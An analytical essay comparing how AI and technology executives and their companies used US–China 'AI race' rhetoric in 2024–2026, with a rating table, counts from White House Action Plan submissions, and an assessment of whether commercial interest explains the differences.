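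In June 2025 Wang left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab, as Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale. The two companies had already worked together on Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's model. Scale's Pentagon business grew quickly after he left. Dan Tadross, the head of Scale's public sector business, said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first $100 million.

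Wang feared theft and had said that America would lose if its model weights leaked, so there was some tension in his move to Meta, the company best known for releasing model weights publicly. His group there at first preferred closed models, however.

### Karp on force and duty

Karp is less interested in AGI than in weapons. His *New York Times* essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), appeared on the day Amodei told the Senate about biological weapons. In it, Karp compared AI with the atomic bomb and wanted American engineers to build AI weapons despite their doubts.

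Karp was blunter in August 2024, when he said the US would very likely fight a war with Russia, China and Iran, and advised the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons at full speed (Ma, 2024, *The U.S. will very likely fight a 3-front war against Russia, China*). He reasoned that the West is very unlikely to use nuclear weapons, while its adversaries might. He argued that if both sides have equally good technology but only one has scruples, the other has "a huge advantage". He concluded that America needs much better weapons and must be "tough enough to scare our adversaries" to avoid war.

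Karp's argument about nuclear weapons doesn't distinguish between using them first and using them in retaliation. A country can be unwilling to strike first but certain to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation is what deters an attack. His argument is stronger for smaller conflicts such as the war in Ukraine, where nobody expects a nuclear response and drones matter a great deal. But a weapon that frightens an adversary can also persuade it to build the same weapon, and Karp did not discuss what would happen then.

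Karp's other theme is duty. In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska (2025) call for "a more intimate collaboration between the state and the technology sector". In April 2026 Palantir published a short manifesto with the same message. Fortune (2026) interprets it as a response to employees who resist military work, like those who made Google give up Project Maven. Palantir gained from Google's refusal and would face stronger competitors if other companies accepted the duty Karp describes. This is some evidence that he means it, although Palantir would also gain if the military's total software budget grew.

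In August 2024 Karp treated China as one of three enemies, and he spoke more about war in general than about a race in AI. By November 2025 he was saying, in Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), that either America or China would dominate and that the rules would depend on which of them won. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had already gone further in early 2025. The Stack quotes him as saying "we are at war with China" as the company reported record revenue.

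Karp's politics changed more than his message. He backed Biden and then Harris in 2024, and later gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

### Who borrowed from whom

Wang and Karp spoke of an AI contest early and kept doing so, and by 2025 much of the industry and the government spoke in similar terms. Albergotti wrote in January 2025 that Wang's view had "become popular among Silicon Valley's elite".

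There is good evidence that their ideas reached influential people. Wang shared a home with Altman during the pandemic, and Congress printed Wang's essay in 2023. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, became one of Trump's chief advisers on AI, and that Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp, became a senior official at the State Department.

None of this shows that Altman or Amodei copied them. Altman was reportedly warning officials about China in 2017, five years before Wang's essay, and Amodei credited his strategy to RAND. Wang may have been borrowing too, since the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had used the phrases "we must win" and "a values competition" in 2021. In 2024 Altman and Amodei wrote about coalitions and democratic values, and neither used Wang's most distinctive phrase, "AI war".

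## The leaders compared on the same measures

Of the eight leaders, only Altman and Amodei clearly took up race rhetoric during 2024. Wang and Karp were already using it, Hassabis and Suleyman held back, and Smith waited until January 2025. Zuckerberg is hard to place, because he had used China as an argument since 2018 and Meta's version of that argument gradually grew stronger.

The table rates each leader on the five markers. It uses the leader's own words where possible, and a company document only where the leader said little. This rule matters most for early 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs signed the company's response (Lehane, 2025), and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's. "Request" covers anything a leader asked of governments, including international rules.

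| Leader | 2024 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy yes; request yes; cooperation some. The July op-ed named China but kept a dialogue with it. | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy yes; request yes; cooperation no. Based on two company texts, the January blueprint and Lehane's answer. |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy yes; request yes; cooperation some. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, rivals could share the benefits once they gave up the contest. | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy yes; request yes; cooperation some. The January article offered none, but in February he still saw some value in treaties. |
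| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Rival no; victory no; democracy no; request yes; cooperation yes. In interviews he asked for international rules. | Rival no; victory partly; democracy yes; request yes; cooperation yes. He signed a post saying democracies "should lead", then asked for international rules in Paris. |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Rival yes; victory partly; democracy partly; request yes; cooperation no. The July letter gave China one passage and opposed closing American models. | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy yes; request yes; cooperation unclear. Based on the company's answer, as quoted by Platformer. |
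| Smith, Microsoft | Rival no; victory no; democracy no; request no; cooperation unclear. He presented the G42 deal as help for the global south. | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy no; request yes; cooperation no. Based on his posts of January and February. |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Rival no; victory no; democracy no; request yes; cooperation yes. At Aspen he warned against a new Cold War. | Not rated. Smith spoke for Microsoft on China in these months. |
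| Wang, Scale AI | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy unclear; request yes; cooperation unclear. He told ChinaTalk that America could not win without better security. | Rival yes; victory yes; democracy no; request yes; cooperation no. Based on the letter to Trump. |
| Karp, Palantir | Rival yes; victory partly; democracy partly; request yes; cooperation no. In August he spoke of deterring three enemies, more than of an AI race. | Rival yes; victory unclear; democracy unclear; request yes; cooperation unclear. The request is from his book, the rival from his colleague Sankar's "at war with China". |

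Only the first two markers, rival and victory, are required for language to count as race rhetoric. Three leaders clearly used both in 2024, and five did in early 2025, around Trump's return, though two of the five did so only through company documents.

The pattern was different for the democracy marker, which neither Smith nor Wang met in early 2025. Wang closed his letter to Trump by offering Scale as "a partner to you and the Administration".

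Meta took up the language of a race most gradually. In March 2024 Meta (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency studying open models, that America could "embed our innovation and values" in AI if developers everywhere built on its technology. Zuckerberg named China in July. In November Clegg wrote in a post for Meta of a "global race for AI leadership", and by March 2025 the company was writing about winning "the AI race against China".

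Some of these ratings compare a carefully edited essay with an answer given on stage, so comparing the companies' advice to the White House is fairer.

### One question from the White House

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD's official record, *Comments Received*, includes 10,068 responses. The companies had the same question, reader and deadline of 15 March.

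However, officials had asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" without burdening companies, which gave everyone a reason to write about winning. The answers are better evidence of which company went furthest in using the language of a race than of how any of them would have talked unprompted.

OpenAI named China about 35 times in 15 pages, counting "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). Anthropic named it six times in 10 pages, and Google twice in 12. Per ten pages, that is about 23 mentions for OpenAI, 6 for Anthropic and fewer than 2 for Google. OpenAI named DeepSeek eight times, and Anthropic named it twice.

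### OpenAI: China in every argument

Lehane made five groups of requests and used China to support each of them:

- The federal government should protect AI companies from state laws on the security of advanced models, in return for voluntary cooperation. Such laws, Lehane argued, are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.
- It should keep strict controls on chip exports to China and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips abroad. It should also lift the limits on how much computing power friendly countries can buy, so that more of the world builds on American AI.
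- It should protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted works, because Chinese developers will use such works anyway.
- It should support data centres with tax credits, loans and guaranteed purchases of computing power, and could waive some environmental reviews. Here Lehane repeated the January blueprint's warning about Chinese-backed projects.
- It should adopt AI faster itself, because China has ambitious plans to use AI in its administration and army. Lehane wanted quicker security approvals, perhaps for companies whose own model ranks in the top 20 on a recognised test.

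Lehane made his most dramatic argument for the copyright request. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use all the data they want and American companies lose the right to train on copyrighted works. Platformer found it absurd that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. Having to pay would make data more expensive, but companies could still use it. Lehane's argument would be stronger if many copyright owners refused to sell at any price, or if finding millions of them proved impossible, but he did not try to show either.

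The argument about state laws has some merit, since California can more easily punish a company in San Francisco than one in Hangzhou. But it supports a single national safety law just as well as it supports the voluntary scheme OpenAI wanted. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, points out that OpenAI was loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

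Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that dropping rules cannot secure a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so Abiri thinks it foolish to give up permanent safeguards for a brief gain in speed. OpenAI could cite the same narrowing gap as a reason to hurry, but it would have to show that safety rules slow development enough to matter.

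OpenAI went further on chip export controls than Altman, who later doubted that they work. Lehane suggested that the government could extend the controls to more of the chips used to run and improve large models, and to the parts needed to make those chips.

### Anthropic: chips and tests

One of Anthropic's (2025) two main arguments involving China was for tighter chip controls. The company wanted to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to require countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could exploit these unreviewed orders.

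Anthropic's other argument was that the government should test powerful models, both American and foreign. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was plain. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. It added that if evidence showed critical dangers to national security, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. Such a requirement could have bound Anthropic, whereas OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation.

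Platformer, whose writer disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, suggesting that it used national security to get a sceptical administration to accept safety measures. Anthropic's text is equally consistent with a sincere fear of China. The company ended by hoping that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries", which it did not need to say to ask for tests.

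Six mentions were therefore enough for the text to qualify as race rhetoric. The count also leaves out an argument about energy. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and warned that authoritarian governments were using cheap electricity to tempt American AI companies abroad. The articles it cited were about the Middle East, not China.

### Google: similar requests, almost without China

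Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025) mentioned China only in a passage on patents. Chinese holders were receiving more American patents, and Google wanted to keep a procedure for cancelling patents that officials had granted by mistake.

Yet Google's list of requests looked much like OpenAI's. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on advanced models, freedom to train on public data, faster permits for power lines and simpler government purchasing. It also asked that developers not be liable when customers misuse their models. It was more hostile to the Diffusion Rule than OpenAI, complaining of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", and it asked for less direct financial help with data centres.

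A company could therefore seek most of what OpenAI wanted without invoking Beijing, so the requests alone don't explain OpenAI's language.

Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". Abiri quotes this alongside OpenAI's warning about the Communist Party as the same kind of rhetoric. The two statements differ on the five markers, because Google did not say whom America had to beat. But Google also favoured narrower cooperation than Hassabis did. It wanted common standards with "aligned countries", a month after he had said in Paris that rules had to be international.

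### The quieter submissions

Meta gave its answer to Platformer but did not publicise it. Platformer reports that most of the answer defended open models, which Meta called "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta argued that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard and spread "authoritarian values". It also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is lawful.

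Meta repeated the argument about standards that Clegg had made in November, now with DeepSeek as the example. It again did not mention the Chinese military researchers who had adapted Llama, although they were the obvious reason to consider controls.

When Meyer compared the companies on 17 March, Microsoft had published only Smith's post on the Diffusion Rule, not its full answer. Palantir (2025) filed its comments on the last day. Scale AI published a summary that mentions China or Chinese technology three times. The company wanted officials to enforce existing export controls better and review them before adding more, promote American technology abroad, and use more AI themselves.

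Scale's summary is much calmer than Wang's advertisement of two months earlier. It refers to dominance and winning, but not to an "AI war". Under the same president, Scale used one tone for newspaper readers and another for officials, which is a good reason not to compare one company's advertisement with another's policy paper.

### ChatGPT as the judge

Robert Wright used three of these submissions to test his suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to win favours. If he was right, the company that stressed China most should also ask for the most help. Wright (2025) explains in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* that his newsletter, NonZero, gave ChatGPT the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic texts and asked it to rank them separately by emphasis on beating China and by appeals for government support, whether through subsidies or loose regulation.

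OpenAI came first of the three companies on both lists. Wright indicates that a different company came second on each, and the counts and requests suggest that it was Anthropic on China and Google on appeals for help. Wright took this difference as support for a view he already held, that Amodei's hostility to China is more ideological and Altman's more opportunistic.

Three companies are limited evidence for that conclusion. If both rankings were random, the same company would come first on both one time in three. The theory is also hard to refute, because both a match and a mismatch would count in its favour.

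ChatGPT is also a weak judge, because it had no fixed scale and might rank the texts differently if someone reworded the question. The second ranking combines lighter rules with subsidies, although a company may want only lighter rules. OpenAI's ownership of ChatGPT is less of a worry, because a bias towards OpenAI is unlikely to have produced this result.

OpenAI came first for emphasis on China in the word counts, and one human reader agreed. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #11* that OpenAI "went full jingoism in the first paragraph", and described Anthropic's proposals as thoughtful but far too modest about the gravest risks. This agreement makes OpenAI's first place believable, but the ranking can't explain why OpenAI wrote as it did.

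### A study of faith in technology

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compared AI leaders' writing more systematically. However, it measured the belief that technology is inherently the best way to solve complex social problems, not rhetoric about a US–China race.

Pérez-Urbina began with 19 executives and investors and chose the seven who had written most substantially on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He took two texts from each, published between 2017 and 2025.

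The coding went sentence by sentence. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind, for example, gets one code for treating technology as the engine of progress and another for predicting a utopia. Other codes record how a writer responds to worries about AI, such as by dismissing them or by proposing a remedy. Each code carries a weight of one or two, and Pérez-Urbina adjusted the totals for length, giving every text a score for faith in technology (PRO) and one against it (ANTI). Two measures follow:

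- Adherence is PRO − ANTI. A positive number means that faith in technology prevails.
- Balance is the smaller of the two scores divided by their sum. It runs from 0, for a wholly one-sided text, to 0.5, for an even one.

If a text scores 10 for PRO and 5 for ANTI, its adherence is 5 and its balance is 5/15, or about 0.33.

The typical text leaned moderately towards faith in technology, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two were extreme and one-sided in its favour. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from 2024, also leaned strongly that way, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopia and claimed that technology drives progress. Pérez-Urbina found that the leaders moved further apart after ChatGPT's release, and that faith in technology generally increased.

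The scores can't be used to measure rhetoric about a US–China race. Pérez-Urbina classed both Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Suleyman's *Containment for AI* as "benign techno-optimism" because they temper great hopes with political and legal remedies. But in these essays, only Amodei calls on democracies to win a contest.

The coding could push the two measures in opposite directions. A remedy that doesn't rely mainly on technology counts double against faith in technology. If a writer answers the danger of autocratic AI with export controls or a coalition of democracies, those sentences may lower the adherence score while making the text more of a call to win the race. The study also has a single author, and another reader might code many sentences differently.

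The study covers only three of the eight leaders in the table. Wang, Karp and Smith were not on its list of 19. Zuckerberg was, but did not reach the final seven. Hassabis, the leader whose restraint most needs explaining, was also on the list, but Pérez-Urbina found no eligible text by him. Texts had to be written pieces of at least 750 words on AI's or technology's effects on society, which ruled out his interviews.

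### What counting words leaves out

Even simple word counts can be wrong or misleading. Platformer reported that OpenAI used the word "safety" once in its submission, but Lehane used it at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage on international standards. A count of "China" gives a patent statistic the same weight as a call for victory, and it misses "adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes".

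A larger problem is that companies make some of their arguments in private. Altman's reported warning to intelligence officials in 2017 would have scored high on every marker except perhaps democracy, but a count of public texts leaves it out, so he seems to have taken up the language of a race only in 2024.

Companies can also pay others to talk about China, and a count of what Zuckerberg or Altman wrote under his own name leaves that out. Transformer reports that in 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

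## How far commercial interest explains the differences

One explanation is commercial: company leaders chose their language because it helped them win revenue, contracts, subsidies or lighter regulation. If so, the companies that gain most from government favours would talk most forcefully about beating China, companies that earn money in China would use softer language, and each company would ask for policies that suit its own business. There is strong evidence that companies' policy requests matched their business interests. Companies with Chinese revenue tended to use softer language in 2024, but that pattern did not hold in 2025. How much a company stood to gain from Washington is a poor predictor of how its leader spoke.

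The AI Now Institute made a full case for the commercial explanation in 2025. It argued that talk of a race between nations wins American companies support from their own government, and perhaps from others that fear falling behind. The institute said such talk also lets the companies dismiss calls for accountability as harmful to the nation, and makes them look too strategically important to fail. It added that OpenAI had threatened to relocate if the government didn't support it enough. That threat works only if officials think losing the company would matter, and talk of a race encourages them to think so.

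### The study of the race narrative

*When the chips are down*, a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traced how technology companies had promoted the race narrative since 2017. It found that companies had used China to promote a wide range of policies, from export controls and military partnerships to lighter regulation. Liu based her 2026 article in Transformer largely on the study, and her evidence includes newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional testimony. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told her about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

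Liu also argued that the narrative is wrong about China. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. If the threat is exaggerated, the people describing it may have another motive, but they may also sincerely fear it, and Liu allows that some advocates are "true believers".

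Liu treats Anthropic differently from most of the industry. She calls Amodei a key player in spreading the idea of a decisive race to AGI, but connects Anthropic with the Biden administration's chip controls and doesn't list it among the companies that used China to fight regulation.

The article discloses a connection between Transformer and Anthropic. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. This might make Transformer gentler with Anthropic, but Liu also names Open Philanthropy as one of the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

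Liu's history shows that companies often found the narrative useful, but showing that this explains who used it also requires looking at companies that could have used it and didn't. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that government actors and policy pundits largely drive that framing, though critics also blame the interests of technology and defence companies. Abiri notes that senators of both parties talked of beating China at the May 2025 Senate hearing where Altman and Smith testified. Altman asked there for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Companies that talk about China may therefore be repeating what officials already believe.

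### Who needed Washington most

Palantir earned more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments, and Karp was among the leaders most vocal about a race with China. Wang was vocal too, although Scale may have earned nothing from its best-known early Pentagon agreement. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022, and neither Hassabis at Google nor Smith at Microsoft used race rhetoric in 2024. The size of a company's government business therefore doesn't predict its leader's language.

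Financial need may be a better guide than company size to which leaders spoke of a race. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 and wanted far more computing power than it could pay for. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion that year and could build its own data centres. Anthropic, like OpenAI, depended on investors, and Amodei also spoke of a contest. Meta is the exception, since it was very profitable and still used China as an argument, but it also had reason to fear regulation of its open models.

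The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* argued in February 2025 that the rhetoric was already producing results, and cited the $500 billion Stargate project. Stargate was to be privately funded, so it is weak evidence that talk of China brought in public money. Investors could profit more directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his 2024 essay on reaching AGI before China. According to Transformer, the fund now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all benefit from the trillion-dollar building programme he called for.

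### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia had far more to lose in China than the AI laboratories did. edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces the figures from its annual report, counted by where customers have their headquarters:

| Financial year ending | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
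| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia used to count sales by shipping destination (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026), so older percentages are not comparable.

What Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 fitted the company's commercial interests. In February he told a summit in Dubai that every country should produce its own AI, an idea Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". The AI Now Institute points out that Nvidia supplies the chips for such projects and wants more customers besides the big American cloud companies. In November he said in Hong Kong that scientific cooperation across borders would continue whatever the next US administration did.

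Huang grew more combative in 2025. In May he called the export controls a failure. In November he said that "China is going to win the AI race", and blamed Western cynicism, export restrictions and China's easier access to energy. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he soon corrected himself, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital that America win by attracting developers everywhere.

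By the five markers that is race rhetoric, since he named the rival and wanted America to win. Nvidia's Chinese revenue didn't keep him from talking about a race, but it fits what he asked for. His case for selling chips abroad, China included, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers write software for the chips they can get, and switching later is expensive.
2. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will build on an American platform and make it more useful to everyone else.
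3. If they can't, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money and experience to improve its own chips.
4. Huawei will then sell those chips to other countries, and America will lose its position as the world's supplier.

Transformer quotes Nvidia as saying that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips.

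The third step is plausible, but selling chips to China might not prevent it. China's 2017 plan treated high-end chips as a weakness, so China already had reason to build its own. The argument also equates Nvidia's success with America's. Selling more chips to a Chinese laboratory benefits Nvidia but hurts OpenAI and Anthropic, because the laboratory can then train better models.

Huang's lobbying had more effect on US policy than on Nvidia's sales. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee (Babic and Wong, 2026), but by late February Nvidia had earned nothing from those licences. In its forecast that month, Nvidia assumed no Chinese revenue from data-centre computing. It made the same assumption in November, although its total revenue had doubled in a year (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

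Nvidia could therefore prosper without China, but it had reason to want the market back. This makes the commercial theory hard to refute, because a company could speak softly about China either to keep customers there or to win them. But OpenAI and Anthropic could also have hoped to sell there, so by the same reasoning they should have spoken softly too.

Commercial interest could explain Jensen Huang's views on exports, which suited Nvidia's business.

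### Musk, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk also had a great deal to lose in China. Tesla makes about half of its cars in Shanghai and earned about a fifth of its 2024 revenue in China. Musk also owned xAI, an AI company he founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. In July of that year he told two members of Congress that China would be willing to work on international AI rules, and admitted that he had vested interests there. In April 2024 he flew to Beijing to meet the Chinese premier while Tesla was seeking approval for its driver-assistance software.

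Elon Musk already disliked the idea of an AI race in 2017, before Tesla had agreed to build its Shanghai factory. He wrote that year that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Tesla already sold many cars in China, so he may still have had a commercial motive, but he was also warning about AI's dangers well before he had an AI company to protect.

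Meta's example shows that Chinese revenue doesn't always soften a company's language. Although China blocks Facebook, Chinese businesses pay Meta to advertise to customers abroad, and they provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Yet Meta's talk of a race with China grew stronger in 2024 and again in early 2025. Perhaps Meta saw little risk, because the Chinese government would hurt its own exporters if it stopped them from advertising with Meta.

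Commercial interest otherwise fits the 2024 pattern fairly well. Altman, Amodei, Wang and Karp ran companies with little or no business in China, and all of them described a contest with hostile states. Huang, Musk and Smith, whose companies had Chinese customers, did not. But Smith took up race rhetoric in January 2025, when Microsoft still had its Chinese business, and Huang later did the same. Although their interests in China had changed little, Trump's return had changed what they could gain in Washington.

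### Requests that match the product

A company's business predicts its requests much better than it predicts its tone. Nvidia sells chips and wants to export them. Microsoft rents out data centres and wants permission to build them abroad. Meta published its models and opposed limits on open weights. Scale sells data and asked for more spending on data. Anthropic buys chips and wants to keep them from its Chinese competitors.

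Even chipmakers and their customers disagreed openly. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei said that selling AI chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but thought it good for the world to use American technology. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports both remarks and the administration's plan to take 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China.

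The government also changed its policy while still talking about a race. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to stay ahead, and Trump's officials promoted American exports for the same stated reason. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for customers abroad. Because the race argument could support either policy, companies could use it to support whichever one they preferred.

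Policy requests that match a company's commercial interests don't prove that its leader is cynical. People may choose a business that fits their beliefs, or form their beliefs through working in it. Someone who sells chips, for example, knows a lot about how customers become attached to a platform. A leader's position changing along with the company's business is stronger evidence of commercial influence. The clearest example is Zuckerberg, who became more cautious about open weights in 2025 as Meta prepared to charge for closed models.

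Altman is harder to fit into this pattern. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he supported investment in open AI in July 2026, although OpenAI sells closed models, and was also talking to the White House about tools that would let the government slow AI development. He may have wanted allies on both sides of the argument. That would also be a commercial reason, but such a loose explanation would fit almost any position.

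### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful new models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have let the state sue developers whose models caused a disaster. The bill is a useful test of commercial interest because the largest laboratories all faced similar new duties at the same time and had to say what they thought of them.

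- **Andreessen Horowitz**, which has stakes in many AI companies, paid for a website against the bill. According to Transformer, the site warned Californians that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- **OpenAI** opposed it in a letter that August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security that the federal government should regulate it. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.
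- **Google and Meta** opposed it mostly on other grounds. Google thought it would hurt innovation in the state, and Meta thought it would discourage the release of open models.
- **Anthropic** asked for amendments in July, including one that stopped the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.
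- **Musk** said that California should probably pass it, and called this a tough decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying that it focused on the size of models and ignored how risky their uses were.

Most of the big companies opposed rules that would have cost them money, which fits the commercial explanation, but they didn't depend on arguments about China to do so. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* finds that opponents of the bill also widely used ordinary economic arguments, and that national security arguments seem especially effective in Washington. It cites Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, who said that policymakers who had favoured regulation changed their minds when he brought up China.

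Companies thus seem to have used the China argument where they expected it to work. Members of Congress have more to do with foreign policy than state legislators, who worry about jobs leaving California. Companies could choose their audiences this way and still sincerely believe that China is a threat, but it means that how often they made the argument is a poor measure of how strongly they believed it.

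Musk's support for the bill could have cost xAI money, because the company was building a huge data centre that summer and its next models would probably have been covered. He was also suing OpenAI, but the bill would have applied the same rules to both companies. His long record of asking for AI regulation therefore explains his position better than a wish to hurt a competitor.

### Advertisements and political funds

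Responsible Statecraft reported in 2024 that Meta had spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, which called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, later argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Meta also set up two political funds, one to influence AI policy in California and the other to support candidates in state elections.

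Leading the Future makes a similar argument. OpenAI's Greg Brockman backs it, but it isn't the company's own fund. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safety rules and export controls.

This spending is better evidence of priorities than speeches, which cost little. Meta's spending supports the commercial explanation, since the company paid for warnings about China in a campaign against regulation of its own products, but it doesn't show whether Zuckerberg believed the warnings. Anthropic's donation matched its business interest in chip controls but also supported rules that would bind the company.

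### Statements and defence deals in order

If contracts made Altman and Amodei talk about a contest between democracies and autocracies, the contracts, or at least the hope of them, should have come first. These are the main dates:

- **July 2023:** Amodei tells the Senate that America should secure its AI supply chain to maintain its lead.
- **January 2024:** OpenAI removes a ban on military uses from its terms.
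- **June 2024:** Anthropic announces exceptions to its terms for selected government agencies, which allow uses such as lawful foreign intelligence analysis.
- **July 2024:** Altman publishes his op-ed.
- **October 2024:** Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, and OpenAI publishes its statement on national security.
- **7 November 2024:** Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce that they will offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.
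- **4 December 2024:** OpenAI announces a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

Both companies began to allow military or intelligence work, then published their essays, and then announced defence partnerships. Companies take months to negotiate such deals, so Anthropic was probably already talking to Palantir when Amodei's essay appeared. We would expect this order if the essays were meant to help sales, but also if the two leaders believed that democracies needed AI and decided to supply it.

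Amodei's 2023 testimony is some evidence against sales as the explanation for his language, because he asked for an American lead more than a year before the Palantir partnership. Altman also asked for public money at the time of his reported 2017 warnings, so they could as easily reflect a commercial motive as conviction.

Companies didn't need race rhetoric to win defence work, and the Pentagon evidently cared more about what they would do than about how they described China. In the summer of 2025 it awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google got the same ceiling as the two competitors that had been more outspoken about China, although by then it had also dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

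### The hard cases: Anthropic and Google

Anthropic is the hardest company to explain by commercial interest because it supported rules that would have cost it money. The usual reply is that chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. The controls may also help Anthropic get scarce chips, since those that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American customers.

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's support for controls on China less well in 2024 than in 2026. In 2024 Anthropic mainly competed with OpenAI and Google, and the controls did not slow either of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the real race to AGI is among companies mostly based in the United States. By 2026 cheap Chinese models seriously threatened Anthropic's sales, which made the controls more valuable to it, but Amodei had been asking for them since 2023.

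Amodei also offended people whose help he needed. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic kept up its hard line on China that May, after giving up Chinese-owned customers and while fighting the Pentagon in court. These choices do not look like a plan to win contracts. Commercial interest can explain why Anthropic found chip controls easy to support, but not why it took so many positions that lost it money or allies.

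Google is hard to explain for the opposite reason. It wanted lighter regulation as much as OpenAI did, but Demis Hassabis, its leading AI scientist, still asked for international cooperation. This is partly because Google needed less financial help and had people other than Hassabis to argue for it. When the Justice Department asked a court in November 2024 to make Google sell its Chrome browser, the company's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, appealed to national strength, saying the proposal would damage America's global technological leadership.

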